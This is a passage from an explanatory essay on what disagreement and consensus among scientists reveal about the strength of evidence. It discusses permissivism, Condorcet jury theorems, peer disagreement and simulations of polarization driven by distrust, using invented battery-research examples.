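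This only partly answers Laudan, because it assumes that later evidence will eventually suit everyone's standards. Another explanation for quick agreement, from Dellsén, is that scientists trust colleagues who have examined the evidence. This explanation doesn't apply when those colleagues disagree. Other scientists then receive mixed reports and may suspend judgement or divide in the same way. A split among hundreds of people can therefore reflect the judgements of only a few.

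### Whether evidence allows more than one rational opinion

Philosophers disagree about whether people who have the same evidence can rationally hold different opinions. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim rational. Permissivists hold that some bodies of evidence allow several. Kuhn's position resembles permissivism. On the reading in *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, he regards a choice as rational if it rests on the values that characterise the activity, so two scientists who weigh those values differently can both choose rationally.

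The philosopher Roger White gave a well-known argument for uniqueness. Suppose a researcher thinks the evidence makes it equally rational to believe the crack theory and to disbelieve it. She could then skip the evidence and take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, since either belief would be rational. But a random pill is a bad way to find out why batteries fade. White concluded that anyone who takes the evidence to support a belief cannot regard the opposite belief as equally rational on that evidence.

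Miriam Schoenfield, a philosopher who defends permissivism, replies that people assess evidence by standards they expect to lead them to the truth. If the researcher's standards favour the crack theory, she expects the pill to give her a false belief about half the time, so she has a good reason to refuse it. This explains why she would not choose her beliefs at random, but it is less clear why she should trust her own standards over a colleague's if she admits that both are rational.

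The difficulty of choosing a starting credence is a strong argument for permissivism. A defender of uniqueness needs a rule that gives everyone with the same information the same starting point. One candidate is to divide credence equally among the possibilities. With two possibilities, film and crack, the crack theory starts at one half. But if the researchers count cracks near the surface and cracks deep inside as separate possibilities, it starts at two thirds. Before any measurements, it is hard to see why only one way of counting would be rational. Defenders of uniqueness can answer that a correct rule may exist even if nobody has stated it.

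If uniqueness is true, people who started with credences of 0.05 and 0.50 on the same information cannot both have been rational. But they may have started with different information, since one of them had watched many crack theories fail. Uniqueness about credences also allows some splits. The groups with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99 had the same credence and differed only in how much probability they required before accepting a theory.

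When people hold different credences on the same total evidence, uniqueness implies that someone has made a mistake. Mistakes are more common when evidence is difficult to judge, so a split might show that the evidence was difficult. Difficult evidence need not be weak, though. A valid mathematical proof can be hundreds of pages long and divide the experts who try to check it.

If permissivism is true, a split may involve no mistake, but strong evidence still narrows the range of reasonable opinion. Suppose the battery researchers obtain a second independent result with a likelihood ratio of 20, which makes the combined ratio 400. Those who began at 0.05 now have a credence of about 0.95, and those who began at 0.50 are above 0.99. Both groups now think the crack theory very probable, although they were far apart after the first result. So if people agree on the likelihood ratio and still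 hold very different opinions, either the ratio is moderate or they began very far apart. An observer who can rule out extreme starting points has some reason to infer that the evidence is not overwhelming.

The two views also have different implications for researchers inside a split. Dellsén describes a scientist who finds that an equally competent and well-informed colleague disagrees with her. It seems she should become less confident, because the disagreement suggests she may have made an error. This reasoning is strongest if uniqueness is true. If permissivism is true, her colleague may have started from a different reasonable credence, and the disagreement is weaker evidence that either of them made an error.

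### Whether the inference is circular

A historian who knows only that the battery laboratory was split can use the theorem to infer that the assessment was inconclusive. But she cannot then use the inconclusive assessment to explain the split, because the split is her only reason for believing that the assessment was inconclusive.

A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash and then explain the rash by the measles without circularity, because doctors have tested other patients for the virus and know how often it accompanies a rash of that kind. A historian who infers from a split that the evidence was inconclusive needs similar support from cases in which someone has established by other means whether the evidence was conclusive.

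Records of deliberation, such as minutes and referees' reports, are the most direct source if they date from before the split. Memoirs written afterwards are less reliable, because people who have taken sides may describe the evidence as more or less clear than they found it at the time.

Stated criteria are useful if the community set them down before it saw the results. If a laboratory had announced a required ratio of 10 and then measured a ratio between 8 and 12, its result would be inconclusive whether or not the laboratory later split. The historian still has to check that members followed the announced rule, for example by comparing it with their earlier decisions. The historian could also give the criteria and the original data to experts who do not know what the laboratory decided, and see whether they find the outcome clear.

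Replications mainly show how strong the evidence was. If other laboratories repeat the battery measurements and get the same figures, the original evidence was probably sound, even if the assessment was inconclusive by a strict standard. The evidence was probably weaker than it looked if they get different figures each time, even if the whole laboratory had accepted the crack theory. Replications done years later cannot show how the community judged the evidence at the time.

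Historians also need to look for these signs in communities that stayed together. Inconclusive assessments can end in agreement, and studying only split communities could not show whether such assessments were less common where no split occurred.

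## How much a split tells an observer

A split can be a useful sign of inconclusive evidence without being infallible. An observer can judge it by two rates, just as doctors can judge a rash by how often it appears with and without measles. The hit rate is the proportion of inconclusive assessments after which the community splits. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of conclusive assessments, whether the theory clearly passed or clearly failed, after which the community splits.

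If the theorem from scientonomy is right, the false-alarm rate for a single new theory is zero. The rate will be higher if, for example, researchers distrust one another's data or conform to the people around them.

### From a split to an inconclusive assessment

Bayes' rule combines the two rates with a prior, which is the probability the observer gave to an inconclusive assessment before learning whether the community had split:

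probability of an inconclusive assessment, given a split = (hit rate × prior) / (hit rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))

Suppose, using invented figures, that historians have examined 200 assessments and found by independent means that 100 were inconclusive. If the hit rate is 0.6, the communities split after 60 of these. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05, they also split after 5 of the 100 conclusive ones. The probability that a split followed an inconclusive assessment is then 60/65, or about 0.92. If the false-alarm rate is 0.4 instead, the communities split after 40 of the conclusive assessments, and the probability falls to 60/100, or 0.60.

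The likelihood ratio of a split is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With a hit rate of 0.6, the ratio is 12 if the false-alarm rate is 0.05 and 1.5 if it is 0.4. A split with a ratio of 1.5 is no better as evidence than the sleeping-drug trial that had no control group.

Even a ratio of 12 can leave an observer unsure. If only 20 of the 200 assessments were inconclusive, a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 give 12 splits after inconclusive assessments and 9 after conclusive ones. The probability that a given split followed an inconclusive assessment is then only 0.57. If the false-alarm rate were exactly zero, a split would prove that the assessment was inconclusive, however rare such assessments were. It therefore matters whether the theorem always holds or only usually does.

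A split can be informative even in a community that seldom splits. Suppose a laboratory with a strong-willed director splits after 6 per cent of inconclusive assessments and 0.5 per cent of conclusive ones. A split is again 12 times as likely after an inconclusive assessment as after a conclusive one.

The observer can use the same rule to calculate the probability that the evidence was weak, but would need different rates, because a community with a strict standard can find strong evidence inconclusive.

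### From unity to a conclusive assessment

People also draw conclusions from agreement among researchers. Solomon observes in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that we often take expert consensus to indicate what is known. But inferring from agreement that the evidence has been conclusively assessed is different from drawing a conclusion from a split, and it has its own errors.

With a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, communities stay together after 40 of the 100 inconclusive assessments and 95 of the 100 conclusive ones. An observer who infers a conclusive assessment from unity is therefore right in 95 cases out of 135, or 70 per cent. The table gives both inferences for three false-alarm rates, with the same invented hit rate and even priors.

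| False-alarm rate | Probability of an inconclusive assessment, given a split | Probability of a conclusive assessment, given unity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even if the theorem holds without exception, an observer who takes unity as a sign of a conclusive assessment will be wrong in 29 per cent of cases, because communities can stay united after inconclusive assessments. The inference is less reliable if communities avoid splitting, as Sarwar and Fraser suggest some do. Suppose communities split after 20 per cent of inconclusive assessments (the hit rate) and 5 per cent of conclusive ones (the false-alarm rate). If a community splits, the probability that its assessment was inconclusive is still 0.80, but if it stays united, the probability that its assessment was conclusive is only 0.54.

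Experts can also hide disagreement from outsiders. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based*, recounts the historian John Beatty's study of a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who wrote it presented a consensus, although they disagreed substantially about safe levels of exposure. According to Beatty, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

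### Counting heads

The number of people on each side can also give an observer strong evidence for one theory, even when the community is almost evenly divided.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, meaning that, given the true answer, one member's vote carries no information about another's. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

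*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) examines what an observer should infer from a particular vote. Suppose 100 independent battery experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, whichever theory is true. One vote for the crack theory favours it by a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A vote for the film theory favours that theory equally, so the two cancel. If the experts vote 55 to 45 for the crack theory, 45 pairs cancel and ten votes remain. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which would take an observer from even odds to a credence of 98 per cent.

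If each expert is right with probability p, and h experts outvote k, the likelihood ratio is (p / (1 − p)) to the power h − k. For a given p, the ratio depends only on the margin, h − k, and not on the size of the group or the percentage in favour. List compares a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. The larger jury gives stronger evidence because its margin is 14, compared with 12 for the smaller jury.

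This depends on the experts being equally good at recognising either theory when it is true. Suppose instead that they like new ideas, and each would favour the crack theory 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. An observer should then expect about 80 votes for the crack theory if it is true and about 40 if it is not. The actual count of 55 is closer to 40, and it favours the film theory by about 82,000 to 1 under List's formula for this case, even though most of the experts voted for cracks.

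The observer also needs to know how reliable the experts are. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, show that if she has to estimate this from the vote itself, the size of the group matters as well as the margin. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that every expert is right 60 per cent of the time or that every expert is right 90 per cent of the time. A vote of 10 to 0 points to the higher figure and favours the majority view by about 3,400 to 1. A vote of 55 to 45 has the same margin, but experts who were right 90 per cent of the time would almost never divide so evenly. It therefore points to the lower figure and favours the majority view by only about 58 to 1.

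### When opinions depend on each other

Suppose the hundred experts belong to five research groups, and each member adopts the group leader's opinion. The leaders judge independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Groups of 25, 15 and 15 people favour the crack theory, while groups of 25 and 20 favour the film theory. The count is still 55 to 45, but it reflects only five independent judgements, split 3 to 2, so the ratio is 1.5 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

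The head count can even favour one theory when most group leaders favour the other. If two groups of 30 and 25 favoured the crack theory and three groups of 15 favoured the film theory, the head count would again be 55 to 45 for cracks, but the leaders would favour films by three to two.

Experts' votes can also depend on each other when no expert follows another, because the experts share evidence. Dietrich and List (2004) criticise Condorcet's assumption of independence for this reason in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Suppose all the battery experts have seen one X-ray image, which favours the crack theory by a ratio of 4, and have no other evidence. An outsider can learn from their votes what the image shows, but no more about batteries than that, so the votes cannot favour the crack theory by more than 4 to 1, however many experts vote for it. If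 the vote is close, she may learn that the image is hard to read, or that the experts read it by different standards.

Miller discusses a similar point from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that another expert's agreement counts only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, so someone who repeats whatever a guru says adds nothing. Miller objects that isolated experts are not ideal either. People who discuss their results can find each other's mistakes, and a large group can divide up work that no member could do alone. So an observer needs to estimate how many separate checks the evidence has passed, which can't be read directly from the number of experts or how much contact they have.

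### Disagreement that supports a consensus

A split over one theory can strengthen the case for another theory that both sides accept. Suppose the battery researchers are split between films and cracks but agree that heat speeds up ageing. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that such a split is a reason to trust them about heat, though a sceptic might see it as a reason for distrust. If the researchers agreed about heat only because they copy one another, they would probably have come to agree about cracks as well. Their disagreement suggests that they do not reach agreement easily, and so that the evidence about heat is good.

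According to Dellsén, disagreement about nearby theories supports a consensus exactly when it is more probable if the evidence justifies the consensus theory than if it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of communities with a justified consensus disagree about a neighbouring question, but only 30 per cent of those with an unjustified one do. The disagreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so learning of it raises an observer's credence that the consensus is justified from 0.80 to 0.89.

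The argument fails when this condition does not hold. Physicists disagree about whether God exists, but that disagreement is not evidence of how they reach agreement in physics, so the contested theories must lie in the same field as the agreed one. A field can also contain rival schools with a common ancestor. If two professors learned from the same teacher that heat matters, and later disagreed about cracks, their students might agree about heat and disagree about cracks without looking at the evidence. Dellsén thinks such explanations are less plausible because they need extra assumptions about why the followers divided, but an observer who already knows that the field has two schools does not need those assumptions.

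Another objection is that disagreement shows that the experts are irrational, and therefore unreliable even where they agree. Dellsén replies that they may disagree because they have different evidence or background beliefs. Even if they do not, the disagreement shows at most that some of them are irrational. The rational ones have still endorsed the consensus, which they would be unlikely to do without good evidence.

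Dellsén separately argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, for a layperson, a consensus on a theory is often stronger evidence for it when a few experts reject the theory itself than when all of them accept it. His reason is that complete agreement may result from groupthink, by which he means that once a majority accepts a theory, virtually all the other experts adopt it regardless of the evidence. In the early twentieth century, for example, several French physicists reported seeing N-rays, a kind of radiation that does not exist, after the eminent physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered them.

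In Dellsén's illustration, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts judges independently, with a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Support for the theory is greatest when 95 experts accept it and 5 do not. Unanimity gives only about as much support as a majority of 86 to 14.

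Independent experts assessing a true theory are about 32 times as likely to split 95 to 5 as to agree unanimously, because even good judges rarely all avoid error. To simplify Dellsén's example with invented figures, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that groupthink determined the vote, and that groupthink produces unanimity half the time and a 95 to 5 vote one time in a hundred. Unanimity then has a probability of about 0.011 if the theory is true and 0.005 if it is false, so it is only about twice as likely if the theory is true. A 95 to 5 vote has probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.0001, so it is roughly 1,800 times as likely if the theory is true. A 1 per cent suspicion of groupthink therefore removes most of the evidential value of unanimity but little of the value of a near-consensus.

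Dellsén also derives a general condition, assuming that independent experts would almost never agree so widely on a false theory. A consensus with dissent is stronger evidence than unanimity if the probability of such a consensus, divided by the probability of unanimity, is higher for independent experts assessing a true theory than for experts influenced by groupthink.

That condition fails for questions on which experts are almost never wrong, such as whether bacteria cause tuberculosis, because independent judges would be unanimous too. Dellsén also makes an exception for laypeople who have relevant information that the experts lack. The condition can fail, too, if groupthink tends to leave a few dissenters, or if somebody pays for dissent. For example, if a company pays five of 100 scientists to reject a theory, their dissent doesn't show that the other 95 think for themselves.

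Neither argument implies that a split over a theory counts in its favor. In the illustration, support is already back to its level under unanimity when 14 experts dissent, and a larger minority reduces it further.

### When a consensus rests on knowledge

Miller asks when shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus. He wants to rule out agreement that is true only by luck, agreement that results from a shared bias or misleading evidence, and agreement that experts adopt for some other purpose, as the geneticists did in 1956. He proposes three conditions, each of which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

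- The experts use the same formalism, basic picture of the world and standards of evidence, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing. They need not interpret the theory in the same way.
- Varied lines of evidence all appear to support the theory, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

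The demand for shared standards resembles scientonomy's assumption of a shared method. Miller includes the diversity condition because evidence can look varied and still have a single source. He imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. It then emerges that tobacco companies helped pay for all the studies. Their money would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

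But diversity alone does not make a consensus trustworthy, because different biases can push people towards the same mistake. Miller's example is the consensus on ulcers that Marshall and Warren challenged. The study that seemed to rule out bacteria supported it, as did accepted physiology, and drug companies had little interest in a one-off cure. Each of these factors could sway different people. An observer who knew only that the group was large and varied would have trusted it too much.

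The conditions are also hard for an outsider to check. Dellsén objects that laypeople can seldom tell whether lines of evidence are really varied and would have to become amateur scientists to find out. To apply his own arguments, they need to know only how opinions are distributed, but that distribution is often hard to interpret without some of the facts Miller asks for.

### What a participant should infer

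A researcher inside a divided community has examined the evidence herself and can ask the other side for their reasons. In philosophy, the problem of peer disagreement is how she should respond when a peer, meaning a colleague as informed and competent as she is, disagrees with her.

According to conciliatory views, she should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with her. On the strongest version, the equal weight view, she should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. If her credence in the crack theory is 0.8 and her colleague's is 0.3, she could simply average the two and settle on 0.55. The case for conciliation is clearest in arithmetic. When two friends add up the same bill and get different totals, neither has any reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

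On steadfast views, a researcher who disagrees with a colleague may keep her opinion. If she weighed the evidence correctly, her colleague's error does not change what the evidence supports. But her colleague can reason the same way, and neither can tell from their own reasoning who is right. Some philosophers take the intermediate position that she should count the disagreement as evidence alongside the data, so how far she should change her opinion depends on how strong the data are. On the abstemious view, she should suspend judgement.

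Before choosing between these views, she should find out whether she and her colleague have the same evidence. Suppose each has seen only one of two independent X-ray images, and each has a credence of 0.8. Averaging would leave both at 0.8, although the two images together support 0.94, as in the earlier example. People with different evidence do better to share it than to average their conclusions.

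If all 100 experts in the vote of 55 to 45 regarded one another as equally reliable and independent, and gave their own judgements no special weight, their beliefs would not stay divided once they knew the count. A member of the minority would see 55 votes to 44 among her colleagues. After adding her own vote, she would get the same margin of ten, and the same ratio of 58 to 1 for the crack theory, as everyone else. If the experts know the count and still believe different things, then some of them do not regard the others as equally reliable and independent, began with very different beliefs, or are steadfast. An outsider can therefore learn something from such a split about the evidence and about how far the experts trust each other.

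Conciliation can also make a community less informative to outsiders. If the 45 members of the minority announced their revised opinions, an outsider would see 100 people in agreement and might mistake this for 100 independent judgements. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that people serving as experts should assess the evidence themselves and not rely on what others say. This still allows some conciliation. A researcher in the minority can privately become more confident in the crack theory and still report, when asked for her expert judgement, that her own reading of the data favours films.

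## Splits from distrust of the other side's evidence

A community can also split because its members do not trust one another's results. Together, the results may strongly favour one theory, but a researcher who discounts half of them will not find the same support for it. Philosophers have studied such splits mainly with computer simulations, in which the programmer knows which theory is true and how good the evidence is.

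### A community that trusts every report

The economists Bala and Goyal published the framework for these simulations in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman brought it into the philosophy of science in 2007. Simulated researchers choose between two options. They know how often the first one succeeds, but not whether the second is slightly better or slightly worse.

Suppose an engineer at the battery laboratory designs a coating that holds electrode particles together. The old coating keeps half of all cells healthy for a year. The new one will keep 60 per cent healthy if the crack theory is true and 40 per cent if it is false. The theory is in fact true. Each researcher starts with a random credence in it. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try the new coating on ten cells and tell everyone how many survived. The others use the old coating, which provides no new evidence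 because everyone already knows its success rate. Everyone then updates on the reports by Bayes' rule.

Each surviving cell cancels a failed one, just as opposing votes cancel among experts who are right 60 per cent of the time. If seven of ten cells survive, there are four more survivals than failures, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5, in favour of the crack theory.

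If everyone takes every report at face value, the group always ends in agreement, usually on the better option. It sometimes agrees on the worse one, because researchers who come to doubt the new option stop testing it. Suppose one member of the laboratory starts with a credence of 0.6 that the new coating is better, and everyone else starts at 0.5 or below. If four or fewer of her first ten cells survive, her credence falls to 0.4 or lower, and nobody tests the coating again. This happens 17 per cent of the time even though the new coating is better. The researchers may disagree for a while, but they never split permanently, whether the evidence is strong or weak.

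### The discount for distant opinions

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, added distrust to this framework with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease in mind. Some doctors believe the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most believe the lingering symptoms have other causes, and point to controlled trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same articles. But the majority tend to regard the minority as quacks, the minority suspect the majority of serving industry, and each side gives little weight to the other's results.

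In the model, a researcher trusts a report less the further the reporter's credence is from her own. She updates by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence:

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) × (1 − P_f(E))

H is the crack theory and E is the reported result. P_i stands for her probabilities before the report and P_f for those after it. Jeffrey's rule does not determine how far she should believe the report, so O'Connor and Weatherall supply a second formula:

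P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

Here d is the gap between the two credences, and m sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows. Her own results have a gap of zero, so she trusts them completely. Putting the second formula into the first gives a simpler version. If w is d × m, or 1 when d × m is larger than 1, then

new credence = (1 − w) × credence she would reach with full trust + w × old credence

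Suppose m is 2, one researcher has a credence of 0.6 and a sceptical colleague has 0.3. He tests ten cells and seven survive, which raises his credence to 0.88. If his colleague fully trusted this result, she would move from 0.30 to 0.68. But their credences were 0.3 apart before the test, so w is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and her new credence is 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will discount his next report more heavily.

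Another result of seven out of ten would still take her just past 0.5, and she would begin to test the coating herself. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 never reaches 0.5. For her, w is 0.8, and the first report moves her only to 0.27. The gap is then 0.61, so w reaches its maximum of 1 and she ignores everything her colleague reports for as long as he stays that confident. A bigger experiment would not have helped. If he had tested a million cells and settled the matter, she would have moved to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 while he moved to 1, leaving a gap of 0.64.

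Influence stops when d × m reaches 1. If m is 1.1, people who are nearly certain of the truth cannot influence sceptics with credences below about 0.09. If m is 1.5, they cannot influence anyone with a credence below about a third, and if m is 2 or more, they cannot influence anyone who prefers the old coating.

O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version with "anti-updating", in which researchers treat a report from someone whose beliefs are very far from their own as a reason to believe the opposite. Another result of seven out of ten would then move the sceptic from 0.27 to 0.23. Lasting splits are slightly more common in this version, and the sceptics end up below 0.01.

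### How often the simulated communities split

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 researchers, in which everyone saw everyone else's results. The better option succeeded between 50.1 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other. Each researcher who tested it ran between 1 and 100 trials per round, and m ranged from 0 to 3. O'Connor and Weatherall ran every combination of these settings a thousand times. Across all runs in which researchers ignored distant colleagues, 50 per cent ended in polarization, 40 per cent in agreement on the better option and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings were included in the average.

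The degree of distrust, m, matters most. No lasting split is possible when m is 1 or less, and above that, splits become more common as m rises. Larger communities split slightly more often because they are more likely to include at least one person whom the others cannot persuade.

Splits were less common when the true difference between the options was bigger, but once trust was low enough, almost every community split even when the better option was obviously better. At a success rate of 80 per cent, a typical report of 16 successes in 20 trials favours the truth by about 17 million to 1, but it cannot persuade people who ignore it.

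In a very distrustful community, a split is nearly as probable after overwhelming evidence as after weak evidence, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. When m is 1 or below, a lasting split never happens. A split is informative about the strength of the evidence only between these extremes, where stronger evidence prevents some of the splits that weaker evidence would allow.

The average of 50 per cent is hard to convert into a false-alarm rate. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), which reports an independent re-run of the model, points out that O'Connor and Weatherall do not break the figure down, although lasting splits are possible only when m is above 1. The average therefore includes communities that could not split. It also includes runs in which a single researcher held out against everyone else, because O'Connor and Weatherall did not want to set an arbitrary minimum size for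 a camp. Lower values of m tend to leave fewer people with the false belief, so many of the polarized runs at those values may show dissent from a consensus rather than a split.

Distrust slows agreement even when a lasting split is impossible. O'Connor and Weatherall found that communities with m = 1 took two or three times as long to agree as fully trusting ones. For part of that time, some members could be almost certain of the truth while others still rejected it. The table gives the average number of rounds before everyone agreed on the better option in the simulations from *Ignorance in Social Networks*.

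| Advantage of the better option | Trials per round | 16 researchers, full trust | 16 researchers, m = 1 | 64 researchers, full trust | 64 researchers, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 16 | 5,121 | 14,649 | 1,710 | 7,197 |
| 0.1 points | 64 | 1,287 | 3,233 | 419 | 1,575 |
| 1 point | 16 | 53 | 129 | 16 | 61 |
| 1 point | 64 | 14 | 59 | 5 | 13 |

If a round took a month, the 16 researchers in the third row would need a little over four years to agree if they fully trusted each other's evidence, and nearly eleven years if they distrusted the other side's. A historian could easily mistake an eleven-year disagreement for a lasting split.

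The strength of the evidence has a large effect on these times. With m at 1, four times as many trials per round shortened the wait by a factor of two to five, and an advantage ten times as large shortened it by a factor of 55 to 120. In a moderately distrustful community, the length of a disagreement may therefore be a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the fact that people disagreed.

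### Whether the discount is reasonable

O'Connor and Weatherall call discounting evidence in this way justifiable, though they do not claim it is fully rational, because scientists have to judge whose work to rely on and cannot observe reliability directly. A researcher who trusts her own judgement will think that a colleague who disagrees with her has probably made a mistake and may also have been careless with the data.

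One objection is that the discount makes opinions depend on the order in which reports arrive. A reader raised it in the comments on *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a blog post about the later version of the model. Suppose m is 2 and a researcher with a credence of 0.5 hears from two colleagues whose credences both stay at 0.8. One reports that seven of ten batteries survived, and the other reports that three did. The two results cancel exactly, so she should end at 0.5 whichever she hears first. Under the model's rule, she ends at 0.38 if she hears the good result first and at 0.42 if she hears the bad one first.

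The blog post makes a different criticism. Everyone in the model is honest and competent, so a researcher who assumes that people on the other side produce misleading data is mistaken. On this view, the researchers go wrong by misjudging how trustworthy their colleagues are, not by following a sensible habit that happens to have bad effects on the group.

This is a fair description of the model, but real researchers do not know in advance who is trustworthy. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a simulation by Holman and Bruner in which one participant always produces biased data, and the others do better if they can learn to ignore it. Another reader of the blog post suggested that if everyone were somewhat unreliable, even well-judged distrust might divide a community. In his 2025 lecture slides, *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall recommends that researchers who need to distrust someone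 do so on statistical grounds, by discounting sources whose results consistently differ from everyone else's. Such a researcher would keep listening to people she disagrees with as long as their data looked normal.

The model also bears on the theorem from scientonomy. All the simulated researchers follow the same rule, yet after a split the believers can be sure that the new option has proved itself, while the sceptics, who have set aside most of the data, are sure that it has not. One could defend the theorem with the same replies as earlier, that the two sides no longer share a method or that opposite verdicts count as inconclusive. But neither reply makes the split a sign that the total evidence was weak.

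### Assumptions that the result depends on

The exact formula for the discount matters little. O'Connor and Weatherall tried several others, including curves in which trust falls slowly at first and then quickly, and got similar results as long as researchers beyond some distance had no positive influence on each other. If even the most distant colleagues keep a little influence, the community eventually agrees, but this can take so long that O'Connor and Weatherall regard the split as stable for practical purposes.

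A more questionable assumption is that sceptics never test the new option. The sceptic stuck at 0.27 would trust her own results fully, so if she coated ten cells and seven survived, she would move to 0.65 at once. O'Connor and Weatherall describe an earlier model by Hegselmann and Krause in which every member is drawn at least slightly towards the truth, as well as towards other people's opinions, and everyone finds the truth in the end. So distrust divides a community permanently only if the sceptics get no evidence of their own.

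Scientists sometimes repeat an experiment because they doubt it. An observer can ask whether the sceptics in a divided field have tried the disputed experiment. If they have, and got different results, the evidence may be mixed. If they have only read the other side's papers and dismissed them, distrust is a more likely explanation of the split. This check is less useful when only one group can afford to run the experiment.

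O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral party, such as a panel of independent researchers who review all the studies, might help in the Lyme dispute. In the model, when m is 2, the sceptic at 0.27 ignores a colleague at 0.88 but gives some weight to a reviewer at 0.6. If the reviewer reported overwhelming evidence for the new coating, the sceptic would move to about 0.52 and start testing it. When a neutral review of existing results ends a split, those results were probably already good enough to settle the question.

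### Factions that form over several questions

Researchers usually have opinions on more than one question, and may judge a colleague by all of them. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended the model to two and three unrelated questions. Each question has two options, one better than the other, and how much two people trust each other depends on the distance between their credences on all the questions together. For two questions, this is the straight-line distance between their credences plotted as points on a square.

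Suppose two battery researchers nearly agree about cracks, with credences of 0.8 and 0.7, but disagree sharply about whether an additive makes cells safer, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. If m is 1.5 and they judge each other on cracks alone, w is 0.15 and they learn a lot from each other's crack data. If they take both questions into account, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.8²), or about 0.81. That distance times 1.5 is more than 1, so they ignore each other's data on cracks as well.

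With two questions, lasting splits become possible once m exceeds about 0.71, and at any given level of distrust they are more common than when people judge each question separately. As m rises, a split over both questions becomes practically certain. The splits also tend to line up, so someone's opinion on one question helps predict their opinion on the other. Weatherall and O'Connor found more of this alignment than in communities that treated the questions separately, whatever the other settings. It was strongest at intermediate levels of distrust. At high levels, the community broke into four camps, one for each combination of opinions, and someone's view on one question was then a weaker guide to their view on the other.

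They also simulated communities that were already divided over one question when a second came up. The new split tended to follow the old one, although which side ended up right about the new question varied from run to run. The old division could represent a scientific disagreement or membership of two social groups that distrust each other.

The blog post reports a replication with 200 researchers and three questions. Its author found no published code for the original and wrote new code. The discount in the new code looks simpler than the version without anti-updating but is algebraically the same. With m set to 2, some researchers reached the truth on all three questions, and the rest formed factions that were each wrong about at least one.

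Such a community would appear to an observer to contain rival schools. She might suppose that each school shared a philosophy, or that the questions were connected. Either could be true of a real field, but the simulated factions form without a shared philosophy or any connection between the questions.

The alignment also affects how much she can learn from several splits. Suppose she thinks a split is three times as probable after an inconclusive assessment as after a conclusive one, and the battery laboratory splits over cracks, additives and charging speed. If the splits arose independently, she can multiply the ratios and get 27 to 1 in favour of all three assessments having been inconclusive. But if the same people are on the same side each time, even though the questions are unrelated, she has some reason to suspect that one breakdown of trust produced all three splits, and the combined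 ratio could be far lower.

Whether factions form depends on how researchers combine their agreements and disagreements when deciding whom to trust. Weatherall and O'Connor note that researchers might trust anyone who agrees with them on at least one question. Under that rule, each extra question would give two researchers another chance to agree, so having more questions could help the community reach the truth.

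### What simulations can show about real communities

O'Connor and Weatherall present their results as showing that a split like the one over Lyme disease could arise without bias, bribery or incompetence. They call this "how possibly" modelling, which can show that distrust can divide a community but not how often it does. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), which extends the same framework to include a wish to agree with colleagues, they acknowledge that many of their results depend on the model's settings.

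One reason for caution about this framework is that its results can depend on the simulation settings. Zollman's 2007 simulations suggested that a community is more reliable when its members see fewer of their colleagues' results. As *Ignorance in Social Networks* recounts, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. They found that seeing fewer results had a notable benefit in only a small part of that range, mainly for small groups working on hard problems with little data.

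The link between distrust and polarization has held up better. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews three families of models that represent beliefs and learning differently. All three produce polarization in a similar way, as people form groups with high trust inside and low trust outside. Two of the three assume that people are influenced less by those who disagree with them, which weakens the support this agreement gives to the link. In the third, distrust develops as people revise their initial guesses about one another's reliability.

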